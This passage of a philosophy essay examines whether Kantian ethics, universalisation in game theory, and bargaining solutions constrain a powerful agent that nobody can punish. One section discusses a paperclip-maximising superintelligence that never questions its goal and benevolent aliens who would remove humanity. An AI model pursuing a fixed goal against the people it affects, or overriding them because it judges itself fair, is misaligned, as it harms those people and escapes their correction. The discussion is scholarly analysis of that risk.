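The reply does seem to work against a shmagent that argues, but a powerful shmagent can take what it wants without arguing or asking anyone for a justification. Only the weak would then be asking for reasons. Even if a shmagent can't escape agency, that may not give it a reason to meet agency's standards. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess can't leave the game, but he may still see no reason to win it.

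The reply is most convincing if agency requires very little, such as choosing means that suit one's ends. Even a ruthless conqueror must do that, but respect for others doesn't follow from it. If agency also requires respect for others, it is much easier to imagine a capable being that isn't an agent in that sense. Constitutivists need a single account of agency that is both unavoidable and morally demanding, and the disputed step about public reasons is supposed to provide it.

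### Whether a powerful optimiser is an agent of Kant's kind

A superintelligence that only wants paperclips, like Thompson's, is a more concrete version of the shmagent. It plans extremely well but never asks whether paperclips are worth having. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, argues that AI systems lack both kinds of freedom Kant requires, since they can't depart from what their programming and data determine and can't give themselves a moral law.

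This argument draws conclusions too quickly about what a system can do with its rules from where those rules came from. Kant counts people as autonomous even though they don't choose their genes or upbringing. Korsgaard's argument begins with an agent asking whether it has any reason to pursue its goal, so it matters whether a system can ask that question. Her argument doesn't apply to an optimiser that only looks for better means to a fixed goal.

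An optimiser can examine its reasoning thoroughly, and discard many bad plans, while evaluating each plan only by whether it would produce more paperclips. Becoming more capable therefore might not lead it to question that goal, even though a good planner has to examine its own reasoning.

Bagnoli notes that Kantians disagree about whether a rational agent must be autonomous, and associates Korsgaard with the view that it must and Kant with the view that it need not. Neither view gives the weak much assurance about a powerful optimiser that lacks autonomy. If a rational agent need not be autonomous, the optimiser could reason well and have none of the commitments that Korsgaard describes. If it must be, the optimiser isn't a rational agent, and people couldn't appeal to its reason. Kant's classification might also make the optimiser a thing, which would have no claim to a place in the kingdom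 of ends however strong it was.

Sanwoolu proposes that designers could still make AI systems follow Kant's first formula. Without being a moral agent, a system would form a maxim for what it was about to do, check whether everyone could adopt it, and act accordingly. Like the intelligent devils, it would conform to the law without caring about it. But it would conform because of how people had built it, whereas the devils conform because others can restrain them. If this worked, it would restrain even a system that nobody could punish, but the designers would have to succeed before the system became that powerful.

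In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) warns that a system which follows such rules may still be unsafe. Its designers might choose the wrong principles or fail to instil the right ones, or the system might misapply them. D'Alessandro also cites Bernard Williams's example of benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until human beings are gone. Williams thought people would be right to resist. A Kantian can agree, because the plan sacrifices rational beings to an improvement they can't share, and a superior mind has no more right to command than the great Aeon had. But the aliens think they are being fair, and if nobody can overrule them, the weak depend on the strong both to obey the moral law and to interpret it correctly.

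### States too important to punish

Bagnoli applies Kant's approach to existing states, which others often can't punish without doing too much harm. The sanctioner's dilemma arises when a state commits a serious wrong, such as violating human rights, but sanctions against it seem to demand too much. Bagnoli distinguishes four cases. The offender may be so important that sanctions would hurt the state imposing them, or would damage trade and security more widely. Sanctions may also cause famine among the offender's population, or worsen domestic tensions that then spread across its borders.

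Analysts usually judge whether to punish an offender by weighing the expected benefits against the expected harm. Suppose a coalition values the benefits of sanctions at 10 units and expects the offender's retaliation to do 8 units of damage. By this reasoning, it should impose the sanctions. If the offender becomes powerful enough to do 15 units of damage, the coalition should hold back. If the coalition also judges right and wrong this way, the offender has made it wrong to punish the offence simply by becoming more dangerous.

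Bagnoli objects that this confuses power with authority. A coalition that holds back because it expects retaliation is acting under a threat, like a person blackmailed into overlooking a crime. In effect the offender has started to govern the coalition, and "it rules by violence". A calculation of only gains and losses leaves this out. Bagnoli adds that the effects of sanctions are hard to measure, and that some, such as changes in a state's standing, appear slowly or can't be observed from outside.

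On Bagnoli's Kantian account, obligations to respect human rights have authority before anyone enforces them, so an offender too strong to punish still has them. The motive to meet them is respect for the human capacity to make moral law, and Kant thinks reason itself can produce this respect. Sanctions can be a violent means of domination, especially if they continue long after the offence, and Bagnoli would use them only when relations are beyond repair. While relations can still be repaired, the sanctioner should think like a policymaker with a shared plan to protect freedom, and should work more on renewing diplomacy than on isolating the offender.

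This describes the wrong more accurately than the calculation does. But it is less helpful to a coalition that must decide tomorrow, because the 15 units of damage are still real and may fall on innocent people. Bagnoli says that the categorical imperative can justify a policy that considers both moral and practical concerns, and concedes that this may look hasty.

Bagnoli also sets the shmagent aside when discussing states, because nearly all states want to remain self-governing. This reply works for states because they depend on one another. Bagnoli argues that violations are self-defeating for "interdependent and mutually vulnerable agents", whose standing and reputation suffer when they break the rules. A state that is hard to punish usually still fits that description, but an agent that depends on nobody does not, so its only remaining motive is respect for the law.

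### Equal standing without a formula for shares

A powerful agent that accepted the laws of the kingdom of ends would learn a good deal about how to treat the weak but very little about how much to give them.

A powerful agent would have to give weaker rational beings equal standing as makers of the law, and it could not use them without their consent. It couldn't deceive them, rob them or force them to work. It would still wrong Hume's weaker creatures if it kept them in comfort but gave them no say in their own lives. In *Theory and Practice*, Kant calls a government that cares for its subjects as a father cares for young children "the greatest conceivable despotism", because it decides for them how they should be happy.

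The powerful agent also could not make such terms acceptable by getting the weak to agree to them. Kant argues that nobody can make a contract to have only duties and no rights, because the contract would take away that person's right to make contracts and so cancel itself. This rules out the bargain Gauthier imagined between masters and slaves, even if both sides would gain.

But the weak can't use the veto to reject an arrangement merely because they would like a larger share. Kant's test for a public law is whether a whole people could possibly agree to it. A proportional war tax on everyone passes, however much they resent it. A tax that falls on some landowners and exempts others of the same class fails, as does a law that creates a hereditary ruling class. If agreement is possible, the people must treat the law as just, even if they would refuse it when asked.

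This gives a powerful legislator a lot of discretion. It can apply the test without consulting anybody, and it may favour itself when judging what others could accept. The right to criticise it in public helps, but the legislator still decides.

Many different divisions can pass the same test. The two neighbours can produce 100 units of food together. If the stronger could get 60 without an agreement only by forcing the weaker to work, Kant rules out the 75 units it might demand on that basis. Suppose instead that, without an agreement, the stronger would have 40 by honest farming and the weaker would have 10. Neither 65 and 35 nor 50 and 50 requires deception or force, and each neighbour could accept either division as an equal. Kant has no rule for choosing between them. John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon both drew on Kant and tried to say more about which terms people could reasonably accept.

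### Whether Kant tolerates economic inequality

Kant seems to have thought that equal standing was compatible with very unequal wealth. In *Theory and Practice* he says that the equality of subjects before the law is consistent with "the utmost inequality" in what they possess, and that the welfare of the poor may depend very much on the will of the rich. He objects to inherited rank because it stops people from rising through talent, effort and luck, but he allows families to pass on wealth. He also denies the vote to women and to anyone who lives by working under another's direction. A wig-maker can vote because he sells a product, but a barber can't because he sells only his labour. Kant admits that the line is difficult to draw. In the state he describes, economic dependence therefore reduces a person's share in making the laws, which is hard to reconcile with the kingdom of ends.

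Von Platz describes an argument by the philosopher David James that this tolerance undermines Kant's whole project. James says that Kant's principles lead to a free market, which produces large inequalities that make some people dependent on others and encourage vanity and domination. People in such a society would be unlikely to become autonomous. But if the state prevented the inequalities by force, it would restrict liberty and so undermine autonomy in another way.

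Von Platz replies that a state can set market rules that limit inequality without dictating the market's results or people's choices. Similarly, someone growing sugar crystals can change their colour by adding dye to the water, without placing each molecule. Such laws, if just, need not threaten autonomy, because they express what citizens themselves would will. Von Platz concludes that Kant should forbid economic inequalities that threaten people's autonomy.

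Philosophers have used Kant to support opposite views of property. Von Platz lists Rawls and Paul Guyer among those who use him to defend economic equality, and Friedrich Hayek and Robert Nozick among those who use him to argue against it. In *Theory and Practice*, Kant mentions great inequality and the dependence it brings and accepts both, which supports the second group's view of what he believed. But von Platz has the better case about what Kant's principles imply, because people can hardly make laws as equals if some of them need another's permission to earn a living.

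Von Platz's principle would also give a reason to object to an extreme difference in power, however the strong party used it, because the weak would depend on the strong party's will. But the remedy is a state that sets rules for the rich and can enforce them. If no state can coerce the strong party, only that party can change the terms, even though the principle shows what is wrong with them.

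## Kantian reasoning as a rule for choosing in games

Von Platz's remedy for extreme differences in power is a state that can coerce the strong. Some economists have turned one idea from Kant, universalisation, into a rule that players can follow without a state. A player who follows it chooses an action by asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Players who reason like this can cooperate even when nobody can punish them.

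The rule captures only part of Kant's theory. Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, observes that it is closer to rule-consequentialism than to the categorical imperative, because players who follow it judge an action by what would result if everyone took it. Rule-consequentialism is the view that the right rules are those with the best results.

### Kantian equilibrium

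A player who reasons as Nash equilibrium assumes takes the others' actions as given and chooses the action that is best for itself. Roemer's cooperator instead chooses the action it would most like everyone to take. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two such players both cooperate, because each gets 3 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect. Neither needs to care about the other. Roemer thinks this asks less of people than altruism does, because they still pursue their own interests.

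The rule doesn't always lead to full cooperation. If a lone defector got 7 instead of 5, each player would prefer that both cooperate independently with probability 5/6 rather than always. Each would then average about 3.08 instead of 3, because one would sometimes exploit the other, and the resulting payoffs of 7 and 0 add up to more than the 3 and 3 from mutual cooperation.

Players often contribute different amounts, so they can't all take the same action. *Kantian Equilibrium* (Roemer 2010) instead considers changing everyone's contribution by the same proportion. A set of contributions is a Kantian equilibrium if no player would prefer everyone's contribution to be multiplied by any common factor. Suppose several people fish the same lake, and one of them is thinking of working 10 per cent longer. A Nash player would ask only whether the extra fish were worth the extra work. A Kantian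 asks whether she would like everyone to work 10 per cent longer, and sees that the others' extra fishing would reduce her own catch. She doesn't consider the harm her extra fishing would do to them.

Roemer also defines an additive version, in which a hunter takes a two-hour nap only if he would like all the hunters to take one. He proves that Kantian equilibria are Pareto-optimal in games where a larger contribution by one player always helps the others, or always harms them, as long as everyone contributes something.

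Roemer uses the same reasoning to explain punishment. Self-interested people have no reason to punish in the last round of a game, but a Kantian assigned to punish will do it anyway if they would like everyone with that job to do it. If he is right, a group of Kantians might punish a strong agent that no self-interested person would risk confronting, unless the whole group is too weak to hurt it.

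### Homo moralis

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull allow for agents who are only partly Kantian. Their *homo moralis*, as Salonia (2024), in *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, describes it, maximises

(1 − k) × its own payoff + k × the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does.

The number k, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of morality. An agent with k = 0 is purely self-interested, and one with k = 1 considers only what would happen if everyone acted alike.

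Suppose *homo moralis* meets a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma. If it cooperates, it gets 3 and would also get 3 if both cooperated, so it values cooperating at 3. If it defects, it gets 5 but would get 1 if both defected, so it values defecting at 5(1 − k) + k, or 5 − 4k. It therefore cooperates when k is at least one half. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 3k and defecting at 1, so it cooperates when k is at least one third. Oddly, an agent with a k of 0.4 would cooperate with defectors and exploit cooperators, because in this game defecting gains it 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

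The condition for *Homo moralis* to cooperate with a cooperator is the grim-trigger condition with k in place of the discount factor. *Homo moralis* gives weight to an imagined mutual defection instead of a future one. In both calculations, the reason not to defect is the low payoff from mutual defection.

This causes trouble when one agent is much stronger. Suppose a strong agent would get n from mutual defection, where an ordinary player gets 1. If it simply asks how it would fare if both players acted as it does, it cooperates with a cooperator when

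k ≥ 2/(5 − n).

If n is 2.5, k must be at least 0.8. If n is 3, even a perfectly moral agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and it defects if n is any higher. So this form of universalisation gives an agent that no amount of patience would make punishable no reason to prefer cooperating. Kant noticed the same gap in the Golden Rule. Alger and Weibull's own definition covers only players in the same position, and they treat unequal players differently.

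They also give an evolutionary argument for expecting some morality. Suppose a rare type of agent meets its own kind with probability s and otherwise meets ordinary members of the population. A rare defector among cooperators then gets 5(1 − s) + s on average, which is the expression above with s in place of k, so cooperators do at least as well as defectors if s is at least one half. More generally, Alger and Weibull argue that evolution favours a degree of morality equal to the tendency of similar agents to meet. This may help to explain why people, who deal largely with relatives and neighbours, universalise at all. It gives no reason to expect the same of an agent that is the only one of its kind.

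### Two contributors with unequal incomes

When players are unequal, the result also depends on what they universalise. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality*, study two agents who each divide an income between a public good, which both enjoy, and their own consumption. Each agent's utility is

ln(public good) + ln(own consumption),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This ranks outcomes in the same order as the product of the two quantities, which is easier to work with. Suppose the poorer agent has 4 and the richer one has 8.

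| | Contributions (poorer, richer) | Public good | Consumption (poorer, richer) | Product (poorer, richer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0, 4 | 4 | 4, 4 | 16, 16 |
| Contributions universalised | 2, 4 | 6 | 2, 4 | 12, 24 |
| Consumption universalised and shared equally | 1, 5 | 6 | 3, 3 | 18, 18 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the richer agent contributes 4 and the poorer agent contributes nothing. This isn't a Kantian equilibrium, because the poorer agent would prefer to double everyone's contributions, which would leave its own at zero.

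If the agents universalise contributions, each gives half its income. Raising both contributions by a tenth would increase the public good to 6.6 but reduce the poorer agent's consumption to 1.8, so the product of the two would fall from 12 to 11.88. The richer agent's product would fall by the same proportion, so neither wants the change.

The agents could instead ask whether they would like everybody's *consumption* to change by the same factor. They would then agree that total consumption should be 6, which leaves 6 for the public good. If they share the consumption equally, both do better than in the Nash equilibrium.

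Sloev and Lianos assume that agents would keep any agreement they made, but still find three barriers to making one. The first is that the poorer agent may do better without Kantian cooperation. Universalising contributions lowers its product from 16 to 12. If the poorer agent's income is x and the richer agent's is y, the poorer agent's product is ((x + y)/3)² in the Nash equilibrium and x(x + y)/4 when both universalise contributions. It does better by universalising only if y is less than 5/4 of x, so with an income of 4 it would join only if the richer agent had less than 5. The Nash formula holds only up to y = 2x, but the poorer agent still prefers the Nash equilibrium when y is higher.

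The richer agent can remove this barrier by first giving the poorer agent some of its income. If it gives 2, each agent has 6, contributes 3, and ends up with a product of 18. Any gift between about 1.33 and 2.67 would leave both better off than in the Nash equilibrium.

The agents also disagree about what to universalise. The richer agent prefers to universalise contributions, which gives it 24 instead of 18, while the poorer agent prefers to universalise equal consumption, which gives it 18 instead of 12. Each can sincerely claim to be asking everyone to act alike. Sloev and Lianos describe this as a choice between solidarity in burden and solidarity in outcome.

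Agents who agree to universalise consumption must still decide who consumes what. The poorer agent could have 1 and the richer 5, for products of 6 and 30, or they could have 4 and 2, for products of 24 and 12. Both gain over the Nash equilibrium only if the poorer agent consumes between about 2.67 and 3.33. Even equals can find it hard to choose among several good outcomes. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) gives a symmetric game in which two Kantians can get 5 each by matching on either of two choices. If they fail to match, one gets 1 and the other gets 2.

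These problems affect one another. A poorer agent that expects to lose the argument over what to universalise may refuse to cooperate at all. The two agents may also settle for universalising contributions, because bargaining over consumption could fail and return them to the Nash equilibrium.

If the richer agent could decide alone, it would universalise contributions, and the poorer agent could protect itself only by walking away. Walking away works here because the richer agent gets 18 from equal consumption but only 16 if cooperation fails. A richer agent that did just as well without cooperation would have no reason to offer better terms.

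### What it means to act alike

Agents in this model consume whatever they don't contribute, so the same choice can be described as how much to contribute or how much to consume. A Nash player would behave the same way under either description, but a Kantian's behaviour depends on which one it uses. Sher (2020), in *Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium*, drew attention to the moral significance of this dependence. According to Salonia, Sher argued that Kantian equilibrium requires a common measure of different players' actions, so that a given change counts the same whichever player makes it.

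Salonia gives an example in which even the names of actions matter. Two players each choose left, middle or right. Both get 1 if both choose left, or if one chooses middle and the other right. Otherwise they get nothing. A universaliser chooses left, because left is the only action that gives both players 1 when they both take it. It chooses left even if it is sure that its partner will choose middle, in which case both would get 1 if it chose right. Swapping the names "middle" and "right" for one of the players means that any matching pair of choices gives both players 1. The universaliser then has no reason to prefer left, although neither player's options or payoffs have changed.

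According to Sloev and Lianos, Roemer (2020), in *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier*, accepted that defining sameness is a fundamental problem and insisted that Kantian reasoning presupposes symmetry. This limit is reasonable, but it means the theory has least to offer where one party is far stronger than the rest, because the players are then least alike.

Roemer had already seen that the choice of measure involves a moral judgement. Suppose one fisher catches twice as much as another in the same time because her boat is twice as fast. If everyone works 10 per cent longer, she still catches twice as much. Treating this as an equal change for everyone assumes that she has a right to the advantage of a faster boat, and Roemer says it isn't obvious why a fishing community would believe that. The same doubt applies to an agent with overwhelming power, because a proportional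 measure would preserve its advantage too.

Kantian equilibrium also depends on where the players start, because it compares changes from an existing pattern. *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (Kordonis, 2016) therefore calls it conservative and adds that Pareto-optimal outcomes can be fundamentally unjust. Kordonis doubts that a badly disadvantaged player would keep cooperating if she could do better by acting alone. The poorer contributor is in this position because it could raise its product from 12 to 16 by contributing nothing.

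### Equal gains over the uncooperative outcome

Grillo argues that cooperation should benefit everyone involved, and proposes comparing players' gains instead of their actions. On his first definition, players act alike when their combined actions give each of them the same gain over the Nash equilibrium. Each player then asks which action it would choose if the others took actions that gave everyone the same gain. Since all players want that gain to be as large as possible, they all choose the same outcome.

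Grillo's example is also a public-good game, in which the players have incomes of 1 and 3. Each player's payoff is the amount of the public good multiplied by that player's own consumption, so Sloev and Lianos's equilibria can be compared with Grillo's.

| | Poorer player's payoff | Richer player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Contributions universalised | 1 | 3 |
| Consumption universalised and shared equally | 2 | 2 |
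| Equal gains | 1.625 | 2.375 |

Universalising contributions again makes the poorer player worse off than in the Nash equilibrium, and equal consumption now makes the richer player worse off. Sloev and Lianos say that the richer player always prefers equal consumption to the Nash equilibrium, but in their model this is false when the richer player's income is more than about 2.4 times the poorer player's. Only equal gains benefit both players here. With incomes of 4 and 8, equal gains would give each player 18, because both start from a payoff of 16.

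Grillo acknowledges that much depends on whether the uncooperative outcome is a fair starting point, since it may itself reflect power. For the two neighbours who can produce 100 units of food together, equal gains lead to the same shares as Gauthier's bargaining rule. The stronger neighbour therefore still gets 75 if, at the starting point, it forces the weaker one to work. Gauthier added the Lockean proviso to rule out such starting points, but Grillo's definition includes no similar restriction.

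Grillo's second definition leaves even more room for terms that favour a strong party, because it counts players as acting alike if their gains are in any fixed proportion, such as two to one. He proves that universalising players can reach any Pareto-optimal outcome that benefits everyone, provided they agree to use the proportion between their gains in that outcome as the standard for acting alike.

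In the repeated dilemma where the strong player's fallback is 3 and the weak player's is 1, suppose the weak player always cooperates. Equal gains then require the strong player to cooperate 60 per cent of the time, which gives it 3.8 and the weak player 1.8. If the strong player cooperated only 35 per cent of the time, it would get 4.3 and the weak player 1.05, so its gain would be 26 times as large as the weak player's. If both players accepted that proportion as their measure of likeness, both would still be universalising. Grillo recognises that players must already have coordinated to agree on such a target. That agreement settles the terms, and universalising only helps the players carry them out.

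Equal gains also require players to compare their utilities on a common scale, which fixed proportions don't. Salonia accepts a similar difficulty in another proposal, which treats actions as alike when they involve equal sacrifice, measured from each player's best possible result. Suppose two people want to spend an evening together but prefer different events. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different events, both get 0. Under Salonia's proposal, each should go to their own favourite half the time. If they choose independently, each averages only 0.75, which is less than either would get if they always went to the same event.

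### Whose position to imagine

A strong agent could interpret the question "What if everyone acted alike?" in two ways. It could keep its own position and ask how it would fare if the weak treated it as it treats them. Or it could imagine being in each position in turn and look for a policy it would want to apply in all of them.

Alger and Weibull take the second approach when players are unequal. According to Salonia, the agent chooses a plan for every role as if it didn't yet know which role it would have. Philosophers call this device a veil of ignorance. Kordonis also uses it, because he thinks a player can't reasonably expect people in other positions to cooperate just to serve that player's interests.

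The two approaches can lead a strong agent to opposite choices. Suppose it would get 3.5 from mutual defection and the weak player would get 1, while the other payoffs in the dilemma stay the same. From its own position, the strong agent prefers the 3.5 from mutual defection to the 3 from mutual cooperation. If it imagines an even chance of being either player, mutual cooperation is worth 3 on average, mutual defection 2.25, and a policy in which the strong exploit the weak 2.5. It should then cooperate fully, even though it gains nothing by doing so. On this approach, it would prefer mutual defection only if the strong player got more than 5 from it.

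Imagining every position therefore helps the weak much more. It is also closer to Kant, who conceives of the kingdom of ends by setting aside the differences between its members. But averaging over positions can still fail to treat everyone as an end. If the strong player could get 7 by exploiting the weak one, the average would be 3.5, and an agent with an even chance of being either player would accept a policy of exploitation.

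Averages can also fail to reflect inequality. For the contributors with incomes of 4 and 8, products of 6 and 30 have the same average as 18 and 18. An agent that cared about the average product would be indifferent between them, but one that averaged the logarithms would prefer 18 and 18. Kordonis allows an agent to consider the average, the worst-off member of a group or the best-off. One of these choices reproduces Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off.

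The agent must also decide whose choices to treat as matching its own. In Kordonis's model, each player imagines belonging to a group whose members all follow the same strategy, and may define that group by class, religion or nationality. A player whose group contains only itself behaves as a Nash player. A very strong agent might think that nobody else resembled it enough to belong to its group, and the model offers no way to show that it was wrong.

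### Why a strong agent would adopt the rule

Roemer finds it strange to call cooperation irrational when it would make everyone better off than they are in the Nash equilibrium. He knows the usual reply that each player would do better still by defecting while the others cooperated. An agent that nobody can punish has the most reason to make this reply.

Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, prove that a Nash player can gain at a Kantian's expense. Suppose that each unit contributed to a public good gives both players 2, and that contributing x units takes effort worth x²/2. Two Nash players contribute 2 each and get 6 each. Two Kantians contribute 4 each and get 8 each. When a Kantian meets a Nash player, the Nash player still contributes 2, while the Kantian contributes about 3.24. The Kantian gets 5.24 and the Nash player gets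 8.47, more than the 8 it would get from full cooperation.

Sloev and Lianos show that a small change to the rule prevents this. Kantians now universalise only the part of each contribution above 2, the amount self-interest would produce anyway. A Nash player contributes nothing above 2, so multiplying that part by any factor leaves it at zero. A Kantian who meets a Nash player would raise only its own contribution and gains nothing by doing so, so each contributes 2 and gets 6. Two Kantians can still contribute 4 each and get 8 each. Under this rule, becoming a Kantian never makes an agent worse off, and it makes the agent better off whenever it meets another Kantian.

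This gives a self-interested agent a reason to become a Kantian, but it is much the same reason Gauthier gave for becoming a constrained maximiser, and it has the same limits. The result assumes that players can recognise one another's type. A Nash player that was mistaken for a Kantian would contribute 2 while its partner contributed 4, and would get 10 instead of 8. An agent that could get 8 by itself would gain nothing from the Kantians' extra contributions, so it would lose nothing if they withheld them.

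In *Universalizing and The We*, agents decide for themselves whether to universalise. The paper assumes that a universaliser feels as if it had received the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does. In the ordinary dilemma, a universaliser that cooperates feels that it has got 3 even if its partner exploits it, much as someone who forgives a wrong may be at peace. If it exploits a cooperator, it feels that it has got only 1, as if guilt had spoiled its gain. In the equilibrium where both players follow the same strategy, each universalises and cooperates half the time and otherwise defects without universalising. Two such players average 2.25 each in actual payoffs, which is better than mutual defection. But against a constant defector, such a player averages 0.5 and the defector averages 3.

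These agents cooperate more often when the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection is larger, and less often when the temptation to defect is larger. In this model, a strong agent that gets 3 or more from mutual defection has no reason to universalise, since defecting always gives it at least the 3 it could get by cooperating.

Roemer thinks most Kantians cooperate only if they trust enough others to do the same, and that people reason this way when they feel they share the same situation. He calls the few who cooperate without such trust saints, and thinks they often get cooperation started. An unpunishable agent may have good reason to trust the weak to cooperate, but it doesn't share their situation.

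Istrate reports Jon Elster's view that Kantian reasoning resembles magical thinking, in which people act as if their own choice could cause others to choose the same way. If Elster is right, a clear-headed agent would abandon it. Salonia replies that a universaliser needn't believe its choice affects what others choose. It can know exactly what they will do and still prefer an action because of what would happen if everyone took it.

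On this defence, a strong agent would need different preferences to follow the rule. Roemer maintains that Kantians have ordinary self-interested preferences and differ from Nash players only in how they pursue them, which suggests that a selfish agent could adopt the rule without valuing anything new. Salonia argues that ordinary choice theory can't separate an agent's preferences from its method of pursuing them. On this view, two agents who choose differently in the same situation have different preferences, and a universaliser's preferences concern imagined outcomes as well as actual ones.

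Salonia seems right about this, at least where nobody can respond to what the agent does. A strong agent that already cared enough about the imagined outcomes would cooperate without a threat, and the profits of cheating might not tempt it. Salonia cites some experiments in which people behave in ways that fit such preferences. But an agent that cares only about actual outcomes gains by defecting against a Kantian who can't detect or resist it, and the rule gives it no reason to start caring about imagined ones.

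## How bargaining theory divides gains between a strong and a weak party

Bargaining theory assumes that each party wants as much as it can get, and that the parties can reach an agreement that leaves both better off than they would be without one. Even an agent that nobody can punish has a reason to accept such an agreement if it offers more than the agent could take by force, and the agent doesn't have to care about imagined outcomes to have that reason. How much more it gets depends on the rule for dividing the gains and on what would happen without an agreement.

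### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who could cooperate in several ways and know what each will get if they don't. He measures their payoffs in utility, which represents each person's preferences among gambles. Utility has no natural zero or unit, so the choice of units mustn't affect the agreement. Nash adds three assumptions:

1. The parties won't settle for an outcome if another would be better for both.
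2. If they would choose an outcome from a large set of possibilities, they would still choose it after losing some of the others.
3. If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. Nash says this expresses equal bargaining skill.

He proves that only one rule fits these assumptions. If the fallbacks are a and b, the parties choose the payoffs x and y that maximise

(x − a) × (y − b).

To prove this, Nash sets both fallbacks at zero and chooses units that put the outcome with the largest product at (1, 1). No outcome can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2, because some mixture of that outcome and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The possible outcomes therefore fit inside a larger symmetrical set in which the highest total is 2. The first and third assumptions select (1, 1) from the larger set, and by the second, the parties would still choose it from the original one.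 Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, shows that the first assumption can be replaced by the requirement that each party does better than its fallback.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. Under his rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but each gain is measured on its own scale, so we can't conclude that Bill did better. If the figures were sums of money and the two could pay each other, Bill would give Jack only the book and 9 in money for the pen, toy and knife. Each would then gain 9.

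### Two other solutions

Nash's second assumption is controversial because it means that options neither side expects to choose have no effect on the outcome. A party might still use such an option as a bargaining chip if it strongly favours that party. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced this assumption with the requirement that a party shouldn't lose when its possibilities improve. For two parties, their solution is the same as Gauthier's minimax relative concession, which gives each the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

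The egalitarian solution, which Kalai proposed in 1977, gives both parties equal gains over their fallbacks. It needs a common scale for utilities, like Grillo's rule of equal gains and unlike the other two solutions.

### One hundred to divide

Suppose a strong and a weak party can produce 100 together and nothing apart. The strong party could instead seize the weak party's tools and produce 80 alone, leaving the weak party with nothing. The surplus from agreeing is therefore 20.

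If two parties can divide 100 by cooperating, and without a deal the strong party would get 80 and the weak party nothing, then cooperation creates a surplus of 20. Nash's solution maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. It gives the strong party 90 and the weak party 10, so that each gains 10, because 10 × 10 is larger than, say, 15 × 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same share of the most it could gain, which here is half of 20. The egalitarian solution makes the gains equal, so each party again gains 10.

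| If they don't agree | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong party seizes 80 | 90, 10 | 90, 10 | 90, 10 |
| Both get nothing | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

Nash assumes that the parties are equally skilled at bargaining, so the strong party gets more only because it has a better fallback, meaning what it could get without the other's consent.

The solutions give the same division because each unit the strong party gives up is worth one unit to the weak party. Suppose instead that the weak party's utility is the square root of its share, so each extra unit matters less to it than the last. If the strong party can seize 80 units, Nash's solution gives the weak party about 6.7 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution about 7.6. If both fallbacks are zero, the figures are 33.3 and 38.2. The fallback still affects the weak party's share far more than the choice between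 these two solutions does. The egalitarian solution would give the weak party 16 units in the first case and 90.5 in the second, but those figures depend on how one compares the two parties' utilities.

When payoffs are transferable, meaning that the parties can pay each other in something both value at the same constant rate, the weak party's share is half of what a seizure would waste. If the strong party could seize 98 out of 100, seizure would waste 2, so the weak party would get 1. If the strong party could seize all 100, it would have no reason to accept less.

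*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) describes a case from the political scientist Robert Powell in which two countries dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each, the stronger country has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 90 − 10, or 80, to the stronger country and 10 − 10, or 0, to the weaker. If they instead let a simulation of the war that both trust decide who gets the territory, they would get 90 and 10 on average. Both would do better than by fighting, but their average shares would still match their odds of winning a war.

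If the weaker country would lose 30 from war instead of 10, its fallback would be −20. With transferable payoffs, the stronger country would then get 100 and the weaker one nothing. A strong party can therefore improve its terms by making disagreement worse for the other side, even if it gains nothing directly from the harm.

### Bargaining with threats

Nash's first model assumes that neither party can affect the other's welfare without consent. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, drops that assumption. Each party first chooses a threat, which it must carry out if negotiations fail. The two then bargain, and their fallback is what would happen if both threats were carried out.

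Suppose that payoffs are transferable, that T is the largest total the parties can produce, and that the threats would leave the strong party with a and the weak party with b. They split the surplus equally, so the strong party gets

a + (T − a − b)/2 = (T + a − b)/2.

The payoffs the two parties would get without an agreement affect the division only through the difference between them. The strong party therefore chooses the threat that would put it furthest ahead of the weak party, and the weak party tries to keep the difference small. If cooperation yields a total payoff of T, the strong party ends up with half of T plus half of the largest difference it can force.

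Suppose that in the worked case the strong party could also destroy the weak party's home. Carrying out this threat would leave the strong party with 80 and the weak party with −60, a difference of 140. The agreement therefore gives the strong party (100 + 140)/2, or 120, and the weak party −20. The weak party hands over everything the two produce, plus 20 from what it already owns.

This bargain is efficient, because nobody destroys anything and the total is still 100. It is also egalitarian in the technical sense, because each party ends up 40 better off than if the strong party had carried out its threat.

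A threat can be worth making even if carrying it out would hurt the party that makes it. If the strong party could threaten an outcome of 50 for itself and −100 for the weak party, the difference would be 150 and the strong party would get 125 instead of 120. The weak party can also use threats, and resistance too weak to deter a seizure can still reduce the tribute. If the weak party could sabotage the seized tools, so that the original threat left the strong party with 40 instead of 80, the terms would change from 120 for the strong party and −20 for the weak party to 100 and 0.

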